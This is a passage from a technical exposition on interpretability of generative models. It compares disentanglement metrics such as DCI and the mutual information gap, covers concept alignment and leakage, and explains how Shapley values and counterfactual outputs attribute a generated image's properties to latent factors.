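Coordinate 1 scores 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53. Coordinate 2 scores 1 because it matters only for position. Both rows add up to 1, so the coordinates have equal weight and the overall disentanglement is 0.77. Coordinate 1 loses almost half of its score because one tenth of its importance is for a second factor, so a middling result doesn't necessarily mean that the coordinates are badly mixed.

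The scores also depend on the regressor. Eastwood and Williams trained four models, each with ten coordinates, on rendered pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. They then computed the scores with a linear regressor and with a random forest, which can also fit curved relationships.

| Model | Disentanglement, linear | Disentanglement, forest | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, forest |
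|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The same VAE scores 0.67 or 0.86 depending on the regressor, and it scores slightly higher than β-VAE with one regressor and lower with the other. This is partly because the teapot can turn through a full circle. Several coordinates resembled sines and cosines of the angle, and a linear regressor can't recover the angle from those. DCI scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same kind of regressor.

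### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap, which Chen and colleagues introduced with β-TCVAE, needs no regressor. For each factor, the metric measures how much information every coordinate carries about it. It then takes the difference between the two highest values, as *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains. Finally, it divides this difference by the factor's entropy, so that the best possible score is 1, and averages the results over the factors.

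Suppose half the images show hearts and half ellipses, and half the objects of each shape are large. If two coordinates both record the shape, each carries 1 bit about it, so the gap is 0. Suppose instead that a single coordinate takes four values, one for each combination of shape and size, and the other coordinates carry nothing. That coordinate has 1 bit about shape and 1 bit about size, so the gap is 1, its maximum, even though changing the coordinate can change both factors. Its DCI disentanglement would be 0 if it were equally important for both. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) reports both scores because DCI disentanglement detects this weakness.

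The gap also penalises arrangements that are good enough for an explanation. If a model stores rotation as a cosine and a sine, the two coordinates carry equal information about the angle, so the gap for rotation is zero. This arrangement still counts as disentangled under the group-based definition.

A third common score, separated attribute predictability (SAP), also takes the gap between the best two coordinates but measures how well each one predicts the factor. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) still uses all three. In one of its comparisons, FactorVAE scores 0.38 on the mutual information gap, 0.55 on DCI disentanglement and 0.19 on SAP, so a number is hard to interpret without knowing which score it is.

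### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues ranked their thousands of VAEs by each score and compared the rankings. Nearly all the scores agreed strongly on dSprites and its coloured variants, but only mildly on the other datasets, such as Cars3D and Shapes3D. All of these datasets have known factors, so the comparison can't show how well the scores would agree on ordinary photographs.

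Metrics that correlate strongly overall can still differ widely on particular models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* compares a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE trained on Shapes3D, whose latent traversals look about equally good. The FactorVAE has twice the mutual information gap, 0.66 against 0.33, but lower DCI disentanglement, 0.77 against 0.94. This is because the gap penalises a factor that is spread over several coordinates, while DCI disentanglement penalises a coordinate that mixes several factors.

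Which factors appear most entangled also depends on how one estimates the link between coordinates and factors. For one Shapes3D model, they were object colour and size when measured by a regressor's importances, but viewing angle and wall colour when measured by mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend computing the DCI score from both estimates. They found the scores stable with 10,000 labelled images but much less stable with 100, which is a problem for anyone who has to label images by hand.

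### Interventions on the data and on the generator

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) introduces an interventional robustness score, which measures how far one of the model's coordinates moves when factors that it should ignore take new values. The score tests the encoder, because the interventions change the factors of the data rather than the model's coordinates.

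For a coordinate zᵢ that should record size, let a be a size and b a setting of all the other factors. The disagreement is

| E[zᵢ | do(size = a)] − E[zᵢ | do(size = a, others = b)] |,

where "do" means that someone sets the factor instead of waiting for images in which it has that value. One takes the largest disagreement over all b and averages it over the sizes a. Suppose the coordinate averages 1.0 for hearts of one size but gives 1.3 when such a heart is at the left edge. If no other setting moves it further, the largest disagreement for that size is 0.3. A coordinate that depends on size alone has none. Because the measure uses the worst case, a fault that appears only at the edge of the canvas counts in full, whereas it might barely affect an average importance.

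Suter and colleagues designed the score for factors that may be correlated but don't cause each other. In their example, a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours, so comparing all the cubes with all the spheres would also compare their colours. To estimate the effect of shape alone, one averages over the colours in their overall proportions. Ordinary labelled data is then enough if it includes enough of the combinations of factors. Locatello and colleagues found that the robustness score correlated only weakly with the other scores they compared, and they suspect this is because of the way it is computed.

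A test of the generator works in the opposite direction, by setting a coordinate, generating an output and measuring which of its factors changed. In latent traversals, people judge the changes by eye, while He and colleagues' precision ratio uses classifiers to score the generated faces. Their unit for a big nose shows why the test is necessary, since it carried information about noses but changed other attributes almost as much as the nose.

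In a model with both an encoder and a generator, if the encoder separates the factors, the generator sometimes does too. Suppose the encoder gives each image one coordinate for size and one for position, and the generator rebuilds every training image exactly from those coordinates. Raising the size coordinate for an image of a heart gives the coordinates the encoder would assign to a larger heart in the same place. If that larger heart was in the training data, the generator draws it correctly.

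This argument fails if the model has two coordinates for size. They always agree in training, so changing only one produces a combination that no training image has, and the generated size might match either coordinate or neither. Both coordinates would have a perfect disentanglement score of 1. Completeness would reveal the problem, since it would be only 0.37 (1 − log₃ 2) if the model had three coordinates and size were split equally between two. Explaining outputs by changing single coordinates therefore requires checking completeness as well as disentanglement.

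### Combinations that the model never saw

The argument also fails if the larger heart never appeared in that position during training. Researchers can test this case by leaving some combinations out of the training data. For example, they could remove all hearts rotated by between 90 and 180 degrees, but keep hearts at other angles and other shapes at those angles. A model that represents shape and rotation as separate concepts should be able to draw the missing hearts by combining two values it has learned.

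Montero and colleagues tested disentanglement methods on unseen combinations of this kind. According to the summary in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023), the methods failed to keep the factors separate on inputs unlike the training data. A method that scores well on familiar images may therefore fail on new combinations.

If a model rebuilds an unseen heart badly, though, the encoder may have assigned the wrong coordinates, or the generator may be unable to draw from the right ones. To test the generator alone, one can combine the shape coordinate from a heart at a familiar angle with the rotation coordinates from another shape at the missing angle. This test can mislead on dSprites because β-VAE's rotation coordinates depend on each shape's symmetry, so a value taken from a square doesn't specify an angle for a heart. Combinations of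 shape and colour would make a cleaner test.

The supervised method of El Harzli and colleagues did better on one combination missing from its training prompts, blond hair with blue eyes. But the image model itself had presumably been trained on many pictures of blond people with blue eyes, so the result is stronger evidence that the learned blocks can be recombined than that the generator can draw something new.

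### Matching the concepts of a person

A coordinate can match a ground-truth factor that means nothing to the person reading the explanation. For example, Marconato and colleagues note that biological processes most people couldn't describe cause a ripe apple's appearance, whereas "redness" is easy to understand but isn't one of the causes. People also differ in the terms they use. A doctor may need the term "intraepithelial", which a patient wouldn't understand. Marconato and colleagues therefore define interpretability as alignment, a match between the model's concepts and those of a particular person. They write about explaining classifiers' decisions, but their definition concerns only how a model represents its input, so it also applies to a generative model's encoder.

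They describe alignment through a game of transferring names. Imagine that a person has a set of knobs, one for each concept they use, and a display of the model's coordinates. Turning the "size" knob enlarges the heart in the image that the encoder receives. If the person can see which coordinate responds, they can call it "size". The transfer works if two conditions hold:

1. Each coordinate responds to only one knob, whatever the settings of the others.
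2. As that knob turns in one direction, the coordinate on average keeps rising or keeps falling.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment requires more than disentanglement. Suppose a coordinate records the six dSprites sizes, from smallest to largest, as 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3. It depends only on size, and a random forest could decode it perfectly. But raising it from 4 to 5 and then to 6 would turn the smallest heart into the second largest and then into the third smallest. Someone who knew only that the coordinate was named "size" could not predict the effect of changing it. A coordinate equal to the cube of the size avoids this problem because it always rises with size.

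The definition extends to groups of coordinates. A group may mix its concepts if a person can still follow the mixture, as when a model stores an object's position as a distance and an angle. Putting nose shape and sky colour in one group would be confusing. Marconato and colleagues leave user studies to determine which mixtures people can follow.

No existing score measures all of this. DCI with a linear regressor comes close, because it is highest when each coordinate is a scaled copy of one factor, but it gives the cube a lower score. Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure the conditions separately. Suter and colleagues' score or DCI can test the separation. To test the second condition, one changes a factor by various amounts and checks whether larger changes in it go with larger changes in the coordinates.

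Alignment also reduces the data needed to name a model's coordinates. With ten yes-or-no concepts, one intervention on each is enough to find the matching coordinates in an aligned model. If the model has mixed the concepts in a complicated but reversible way, up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples might be necessary.

With a generator, however, the person usually changes the model's coordinates rather than their own concepts, and the two kinds of change can have different effects. Marconato and colleagues imagine a piece of metal whose temperature affects its colour. The model's coordinates for temperature and colour both match the person's concepts, but the model has no link between them. Heating real metal changes both coordinates, but raising the temperature coordinate leaves the colour coordinate unchanged. A generator with these coordinates would draw hot metal in its cold colour, even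 though both coordinates were named correctly. To rule this out, they also require an intervention on the person's concepts to have the same result as the matching intervention on the model's.

An explanation can be false even when its concepts match the factors perfectly. Marconato and colleagues treat faithfulness to the model as a separate requirement, because a person might fully understand a set of concepts that the model doesn't use.

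### Concept leakage

A coordinate can fit its name and still carry information that the name leaves out, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a classifier has only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the fur coordinate is usually 0.8 for cats and 0.9 for dogs, the classifier can use it to tell them apart, even though the concept of fur should be useless for this task.

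Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by choosing a label that depends only on factors the concepts should not contain. Leakage is the difference in average log-probability between the best possible prediction of the label from the concepts and the best prediction that ignores them. If the label has two equally likely values, leakage can be at most 1 bit. They prove that a representation has no leakage if it carries no information about the excluded factors.

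*GlanceNets* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, tests this on classifiers. A GlanceNet trains an encoder and generator like those of a VAE, uses labels to tie some coordinates to named factors, and classifies images from those coordinates alone. It also rejects images that differ too much from the training data, either because the generator rebuilds them badly or because their coordinates are far from those of every known class. The paper compares GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models, classifiers that also learn named concepts from labels but have no generator or rejection step. GlanceNets had better alignment, measured by linear DCI, in 13 of 15 comparisons. Their advantage was clearest on dSprites and MPI3D. On photographs of celebrities, both methods did poorly when only 1 per cent of the images had labels.

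For the leakage tests, the researchers trained models to recognise only the handwritten digits 4 and 5. They then tried to tell odd from even among the other eight digits, using just the coordinates for "4" and "5". In a second test, models learned the shape, size and rotation of dSprites objects that all sat near one point. The researchers then moved the objects around the canvas and tried to classify them by position. A score of zero means no better than guessing, and 100 per cent means perfect classification.

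| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | 2% | negligible |

The 28 per cent for digits corresponds to a correct answer for 64 per cent of images. The dSprites result is more striking, because coordinates trained with full labels for shape, size and rotation almost completely revealed whether an object was in the chosen region.

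The table also shows that better alignment did not prevent leakage. Without rejection, GlanceNets leaked slightly more than concept bottleneck models on digits and considerably more on dSprites. The full version leaked little because it rejected about 85 per cent of the unfamiliar digits and gave them random labels. These results don't contradict the later proof that aligned concepts can't leak, because the models were aligned only on images like those in training, but they do limit what the proof guarantees in practice.

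Rejection is also less useful for explaining a generator, because it lets a classifier decline to answer but leaves the extra information in the coordinates. If a generator's "size" coordinate also carries position, raising it might move the heart as well as enlarge it, and an explanation that mentions only size would be incomplete. The leakage tests only read the coordinates, so checking whether this happens requires changing the coordinate and looking at the picture.

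### Concepts that image generators suppress or exaggerate

The factors behind real images are not known, but one can still compare how often a concept appears in photographs and in a generator's outputs. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison for four text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, which all four models were trained on, and had each model generate a new image from every caption.

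Their 32,000 concepts are the units of a sparse autoencoder, but not one trained on any of the generators. It represents the activations of DINOv2, a separate network for analysing images, and the study treats the generators as black boxes. For each unit k, they compute

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images),

where the function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, with ½ for no difference. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, which correspond to average differences of about 2.2 in either direction.

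Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Wood textures in the background, palm trees and dark shadows under animals were exaggerated. Suppression was more common than exaggeration in all four models. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar values of δ, with a correlation of 0.82, while version 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Some gaps appeared in only one model. For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three included. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have the largest discrepancies.

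These results describe outputs, so they don't establish that Stable Diffusion lacks an internal concept of a bird feeder. It might have one that the caption fails to activate. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the differences between individual images to vague or inaccurate captions. A close match doesn't always mean that the generator followed the caption either, because some of the closest matches came from images that seemed to copy a template from the training data. The method can also only find concepts that DINOv2 represents well. Researchers can use the study to choose which properties to investigate, but they would have to intervene inside the generator to explain why a particular image lacks a bird feeder.

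### Disentanglement and interpretability in recommender models

Researchers often assume that a more disentangled model is easier to interpret. Locatello and colleagues didn't test this in their large study. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) examines it for models that recommend films, books and other items. These models summarise each user as a list of coordinates and predict what the user will choose, so the study covers predictions, not generated images or texts.

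Dervishaj and colleagues trained five models on four datasets. Datasets of this kind have no ground-truth factors, so they made substitutes from item categories. For example, a user had the factor "children's picture books" if at least half of the user's books belonged to that category. They trained a classifier to predict each factor from the coordinates and computed DCI disentanglement and completeness.

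To measure interpretability, Dervishaj and colleagues used LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. For each factor's classifier, they averaged each coordinate's contribution across users. The interpretability score is high if the classifiers for different factors rely on different coordinates. The score's correlation with disentanglement was between 0.51 and 0.95, which they describe as strong.

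The correlation between the two scores is partly a result of how they are defined. Both come from the same classifiers and depend on how the importance of the coordinates differs between factors. Both are 1 when every factor has its own coordinate, and 0 when all the classifiers rely on the coordinates in the same proportions. The correlation therefore mainly shows that two ways of measuring importance agree. No people took part in the study, so the correlation is not evidence that anyone found the more disentangled models easier to understand.

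A previous study reported a disentanglement of 0.745 for β-VAE on MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings, but Dervishaj and colleagues obtained 0.188 when they tried to reproduce this. On a set of children's books, the figures were 0.484 and 0.105. Trying other classifiers did not close the gap, and they did not have the original code. Differences in how the two teams constructed the factors may explain part of the gap. PureSVD, a simple matrix method with no term to encourage disentanglement, had the highest disentanglement on two of the four datasets, ahead of both models designed to encourage it.

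## Dividing a property of an output among the factors

When a generator g draws a large white square in the top half of the canvas, we might ask how much of the white there comes from the square's size and how much from its position. Answering this requires a property h, which maps an output to a number, and a rule for dividing h(g(z)) among the coordinates of z. The division isn't obvious even if the generator separates its factors perfectly, because factors interact. For example, enlarging the square adds white to the top half only if the square is there.

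### Shapley values over latent coordinates

Shapley values, which researchers often use to score pixels, can also divide a number among latent coordinates. Let N be the set of all n coordinates, and let v(S) be the average value of the property when only the coordinates in S keep their actual values. Coordinate i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. An equivalent method is to fix the coordinates one at a time, note how much v changes when i's turn comes, and average over all possible orders.

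De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, define v(S) by mixing examples. They keep the coordinates in S, take the others from a randomly chosen example, decode the mixture, and average the result over many such examples. If z_S stands for the kept coordinates and z′ for the ones from the other example, then

v(S) = E[h(g(z_S, z′))].

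In that work, h is a classifier's probability for one class, so the results explain the classifier's decisions. But the formula accepts any function of an image, and it suits generated outputs slightly better than photographs. To explain the classification of a photograph, one first has to encode it, and the shares then add up to the classifier's probability for the reconstruction, which may differ from its probability for the photograph. A generated output needs no encoding because one already has its exact z.

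Using latent coordinates also keeps the calculation manageable. Ten coordinates have 1,024 subsets, while the 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image have more than 10¹²³³.

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other division satisfies four axioms, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list. Applied to coordinates, they are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the output's value and the average.
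- Symmetry: two coordinates get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect.
- Dummy: a coordinate that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: the shares for the sum of two properties are the sums of the shares for each.

### One generator with two sets of coordinates

For example, a generator might draw a white square with sides of 2 or 4 pixels, in the top or bottom half of the image, at one of two rotations that look the same. All combinations are equally likely. The property is the number of white pixels in the top half, which is 16 for a large square at the top, 4 for a small one at the top, and 0 for any square at the bottom. The average is 5, so explaining a large square at the top means dividing 16 − 5 = 11 pixels among size, position and rotation.

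Fixing only the size as large raises the average to 8, and fixing only the position as top raises it to 10. The two orders of fixing the factors give the following contributions.

| Order | Size adds | Position adds |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 8 − 5 = 3 | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| Position first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Rotation adds nothing at any point, so it gets 0.

Now write large as 1 and small as 0, and top as 1 and bottom as 0. Replace size and position with the coordinates a = size and b = size XOR position, which is 1 when size and position differ and 0 when they match. The generator draws the same pictures with the same frequencies:

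| a | b | Output | White pixels in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | large square at the top | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | large square at the bottom | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | small square at the top | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | small square at the bottom | 0 |

The large square at the top has a = 1 and b = 0. Fixing either coordinate alone gives an average of 8, so each coordinate adds 3 if it is fixed first and 8 if it is fixed second. Each gets the mean of 3 and 8, which is 5.5, and rotation still gets 0.

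The total is 11 in both cases, and both divisions satisfy all four axioms. In the second, the symmetry axiom requires a and b to have equal shares. The axioms determine how to divide a total among given coordinates, but not which coordinates to use. Examples alone can't rule out such a recoding, however many there are, because a and b are independent, just as size and position are.

Coordinate a equals size in every picture, yet its share is 5.5 instead of 4.5, because lowering a while b stays fixed turns the large square at the top into a small square at the bottom, which changes position as well as size. A test of the encoder would show that a records only size. Naming a coordinate correctly therefore does not make its Shapley value the share of the factor with that name unless the other coordinates are also right.

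Recoding each variable separately with an invertible function leaves every Shapley value unchanged. Owen and Prieur show this for Shapley values that divide up variance, and the same reasoning applies to a single output, because fixing the cube of the size is the same as fixing the size. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) states this invariance for predictions. Coordinates that meet the identifiable VAE's guarantee are therefore good enough for Shapley values.

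Grouping values is not invertible, so this protection doesn't cover it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers that use tabular data, replacing each person's age with a typical value for one of 12 age ranges. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, although the classifier was the same. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tried six ways of grouping ages and found that random variation in the estimates couldn't explain such changes in any of them, though the ranking of features hardly changed. Patel also notes that grouping changes the input that the classifier receives, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the representation from that of the new input. Sorting the six dSprites sizes into "small" and "large" and giving a generator one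 typical size for each group would create the same difficulty.

### What the comparison is with

The shares also depend on the reference. The calculation above compares the large square with an average output, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also covers comparisons with a single baseline. If the baseline is a small square at the bottom, there are 16 pixels to divide. Size adds 0 if it changes first and 12 if it changes second, while position adds 4 if it changes first and 16 if it changes second. Averaging over the two orders gives 6 pixels to size and 10 to position. An explanation should therefore specify which reference it uses.

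To find which factors matter across all outputs, De Mijolla and colleagues average the values they assign to each coordinate over a dataset, which gives that coordinate's share of the classifier's accuracy above a baseline. Averaging doesn't work for a property like the white-pixel count, because when the coordinates are independent, each one's positive values for some outputs exactly cancel its negative values for others.

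Owen and Prieur avoid this by dividing the property's variance, with v(S) as the part explained by the variables in S. The white-pixel count has a variance of 43, of which position gets 29.5 and size 13.5. With coordinates a and b, each gets 21.5. The claim that position matters most therefore holds only for the first set of coordinates.

### Experiments on shapes, digits and faces

De Mijolla and colleagues tested their method on dSprites with a rule that sorts images into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half, much like the rule in the square example. They treated this rule as a classifier and explained its decisions through the coordinates of a β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between coordinates.

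Across the dataset, vertical position and size had large values, while shape, rotation and horizontal position had little effect, as expected from the rule. One image showed a sprite of the largest size with no white pixels in the top half. Vertical position accounted for most of the decision to put it in the lowest class. Size had a negative value, since a large sprite would usually belong in a higher class.

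However, the trained coordinates did not line up with horizontal and vertical position. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers rotated the latent representation until two coordinates matched those axes, which they could do because they knew the factors. Without the rotation, credit for vertical position would have been spread over more than one coordinate. The experiment shows that the method gives sensible answers when someone has chosen suitable coordinates, which is a weaker result than finding the factors and dividing the credit automatically.

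In a second test, the rule detected whether a handwritten digit contained a hole. A different VAE supplied one coordinate for the digit and others for handwriting. The digit had the largest value, since a 0 or an 8 almost always has a hole and a 1 almost never does. Writing style and stroke thickness also mattered, because a thick stroke can close a hole.

De Mijolla and colleagues acknowledge that stroke thickness and hole size were entangled, and that the coordinate for writing style mixed 7s with 9s. They expect this to cause only "a small corruption of the explanation", but hole size is almost the same as the property in question. If a coordinate called "thickness" also changes hole size, its Shapley value includes both effects, and readers can't tell from the shares alone how much belongs to each.

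Their third source of factors was a network that edits labelled attributes in photographs of faces. They used it to explain a classifier trained to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity as attractive. Gender had the largest influence, which they attribute to bias in the data, since women were more than twice as likely as men to be labelled attractive. The results include a separate share for everything the labelled attributes don't cover. A similar remainder would be useful for generated images, where a list of named factors is rarely complete.

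### Learning coordinates that influence a classifier

Instead of taking coordinates from an existing model, one can train a model to find the ones that matter. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, do this for classifiers. They divide the coordinates into a group u, which should influence the classifier's output Y, and a group r for the rest of the image. Training looks for the generator g that maximises

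I(u; Y) + λ D.

I(u; Y) is the mutual information between u and the classifier's output, and D measures how closely the images g(u, r) resemble the data. In the main experiments, g is the decoder of a VAE, and D is the usual VAE objective.

Mutual information generally measures association, not causation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues start from information flow, which measures how much the output changes when u is set to different values. In their model, u and r are independent and nothing else influences them, so the output has the same distribution whether u is set to a value or observed to have it. Information flow therefore equals mutual information. They note that the causal interpretation depends on these assumptions.

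The weight λ keeps the first term from dominating. In a simple case with two coordinates in u and a classifier that responds only when two conditions hold, a small λ made both coordinates point in nearly the same direction, the one that changes the classifier's output most. A larger λ separated the two directions because the model also had to represent the data.

The procedure for choosing the settings first trains with r alone and adds coordinates until the images are good enough. It then moves coordinates from r to u one at a time, raising λ to keep the images realistic, and stops when the influence on the classifier no longer grows.

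For a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 8s, this procedure gave one coordinate in u and seven in r. Changing the coordinate in u opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits. Changing the coordinates in r altered features such as slant and thickness without affecting the classification. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, the procedure gave two coordinates in u and four in r. Replacing one coordinate in u with a random value greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while doing the same to one in r had almost no effect.

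The method requires no labelled factors, but it gives up several things in return:

- It separates what matters to the classifier from what doesn't, and the researchers do not generally expect each coordinate to match a factor that people could name.
- It assumes that the coordinates are independent, which makes correlated factors a problem.
- It needs the classifier's gradients, meaning how each class probability responds to small changes in the image.
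- It trains its own generator, so it doesn't explain how an existing generator made an image.

The same objective has another problem in the square example. Knowing the size gives 0.5 bits of information about the number of white pixels in the top half, and knowing the position gives 1 bit. A coordinate with a different value for each possible count (0, 4 or 16) gives all 1.5 bits. If u had only one coordinate, the objective would therefore favour this one, and the explanation would be circular because the coordinate only encodes the count itself. If u has two coordinates, size and position together give 1.5 bits, and so do a and b. Both pairs also reproduce the data perfectly, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them.

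An explanation that uses the coordinate for 3s and 8s is partly circular in the same way, because the coordinate mainly represents how much a digit looks like a 3 or an 8. A person learns by looking at the traversal and seeing which strokes change.

### Correlated factors and unlikely outputs

The value v(S) depends on mixtures of two examples, and when factors are correlated, some mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose every large square in the data was at the top and every small one at the bottom. The average number of white pixels in the top half is then 8. A large square at the top exceeds this average by 8, which is the amount to divide between size and position. Calculating the shares by mixing examples requires generating a large square at the bottom and a small one at the top, neither of which is in the training data.

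If the generator draws both correctly, size gets 3 and position gets 5. If it instead draws the large square too high, with half of it in the top half of the canvas, fixing the size alone gives an average of 12 instead of 8, so size gets 5 and position gets 3. The mistake changes the explanation of an ordinary picture, even though the generator might never produce the faulty picture in normal use.

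One alternative is to draw the missing coordinates only from examples that match the kept ones. If the square is large, it must then be at the top, and vice versa, so size and position each get 4. Owen and Prieur consider equal shares reasonable when either variable determines the other.

This alternative can give credit to a coordinate that has no effect on the output. In one of Owen and Prieur's examples, a function depends only on the first of two normal variables whose correlation is ρ. The second variable still gets ρ²/2 of the variance, which is 32 per cent for a correlation of 0.8. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) explains that only the version that ignores the correlation always gives zero to a feature that the model doesn't use.

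Patel cites earlier researchers who describe this as a choice between being "true to the model or true to the data". An explanation of a generator's output should usually be true to the model, because it is meant to describe what the coordinates do. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that an explanation is meaningful only if it describes combinations that occur naturally. Their example of one that fails this test is telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have led to approval.

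The conflict is smaller for a generator that draws its coordinates independently, as many do. Taking some coordinates from one draw and the rest from another then gives a combination as likely as an ordinary draw, so the calculation stays within the generator's normal range. The problem returns if the coordinates come from encoded photographs, as they do in the method of de Mijolla and colleagues, because an encoder can give correlated values. Even when the coordinates are independent, they may stand for bulk and build instead of height and weight, in which case the calculation divides the property between bulk and build.

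### Methods that explain generated outputs

Recent work attributes the outputs of generators directly, but mostly to parts of the network, words in the prompt or training examples. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values for the 1,987 filters of a small GAN trained on celebrity faces. They switched off different combinations of filters and recorded the entire image each time. This gave them a map of each filter's contribution to every pixel, which they call a Shapley Mode.

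Because of the additivity axiom, adding up a filter's map over any region gives the filter's share of the total brightness there, so a single calculation covers every property that is a sum of pixel values. A property that is not such a sum, like smiling, would need a new calculation. This can be slow, since a similar analysis of the 256 expert modules in a language model took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

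Dixit and colleagues then grouped filters with similar maps and removed whole groups. Removing the filters for brown hair made a face's hair blond, and removing those for teeth closed an open smile. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth left a dark patch around the eyes. These are individual examples, but they show that switching off a unit doesn't simply remove a property. The generator may draw a plausible substitute or produce an image unlike any real face. The filters are also not factors, and a person has to look at the maps to work out what each group does.

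Other methods estimate the effect of removing a component without testing many combinations. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) give each parameter w of a diffusion model the score w × ∂J/∂w, where J measures how strongly the model generates a concept. The score approximates how much J would fall if w were zero. After they removed the parameters with the highest scores for churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image classifier recognised a church in 1.6 per cent of the images that should have shown one, down from 76.2 per cent. Its accuracy on other objects fell from 78.4 to 73.5 per cent.

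This supports the scores for large groups of parameters. But the method gives each parameter a fixed effect and ignores interactions, whereas size in the square example adds 3 or 6 pixels depending on whether position comes first. The method also explains only how the model generates a concept in general, not why a particular image looks as it does.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, present a method that lets users specify the property in words. They trained a language model to answer questions about an image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 while it was still removing noise. They then used gradients through the language model to estimate how much each component of the image model contributes to a property. Changing the highest-ranked components changed the property in the generated images, and the ranking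 varied considerably between properties.

The scores depend on the reader as well as the generator, so a fault in the reader could produce a misleading ranking. A separate test gives some reason to trust the reader's gradients. Yamamoto and colleagues used them to steer images towards eight attributes and, with the smallest permitted change to the image, succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for an existing steering method.

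*Follow the Flow* (2025) describes generating images from some of a prompt's encoded tokens while replacing the others with padding. In one example, "pelican" is split into three tokens, and only the middle one, "lic", makes the model draw a pelican. Generating images from every subset of tokens would provide the v(S) needed for Shapley values, but those values would divide the property among pieces of words rather than factors.

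Other methods give credit to training data. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit for a quality measured over many outputs among contributors such as artists. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) traces one element of an image, such as its style, to training examples. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) follows a factor's effect through the denoising steps by comparing matched pairs that start from the same noisy state. The last two distinguish between factors, but they explain where the model learned a factor, not how much the factor contributes to a property of the output.

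*Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) comes closer to dividing a generated property among named factors. Its generator takes attributes of a handwritten digit as inputs, together with random coordinates for everything else. For each setting of the attributes, the method averages a classifier's output over many generated images, then calculates Shapley values for the attributes. Replacing the classifier with a measured property would give each attribute's share of that property. But the shares would describe the average image with those attributes, so they would leave out whatever the random coordinates added to a particular image.

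## Showing an output with one factor changed and naming the factor

Shapley values put a number on each factor's contribution, but a person may learn more from seeing the same picture again with one factor changed. The changed picture is a counterfactual output, and making one takes four steps:

1. Take the latent coordinates z of the output. If the image is a photograph, an encoder has to estimate them.
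2. Change the coordinate or group of coordinates for one factor, and keep all the others.
3. Run the generator on the changed list z′.
4. Compare g(z′) with g(z), by eye or by measuring the same property of both.

For a photograph x, the edited image g(z′) should be compared with the reconstruction g(f(x)), because x also differs from g(z′) due to encoder and generator errors. With a diffusion model, the starting noise and the prompt must also stay the same.

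In the white-square example, shrinking the large square at the top removes 12 of the 16 white pixels in the top half of the canvas, and moving it to the bottom removes all 16. The two differences add up to 28, more than the 16 white pixels there, because each compares the picture with a different alternative instead of dividing up one total. Comparing the pictures also shows that lowering coordinate a moves the square as well as shrinking it, which can't be seen from the Shapley values.

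### When a pair of outputs explains anything

A pair of outputs explains little unless the other factors stay fixed, because otherwise the viewer can't tell which change made the difference. The new output also has to be plausible. A generator pushed far outside its usual range may draw two overlapping hearts, which shows how it behaves there but not how it draws ordinary hearts. The change should be visible but small enough that the pictures are easy to compare.

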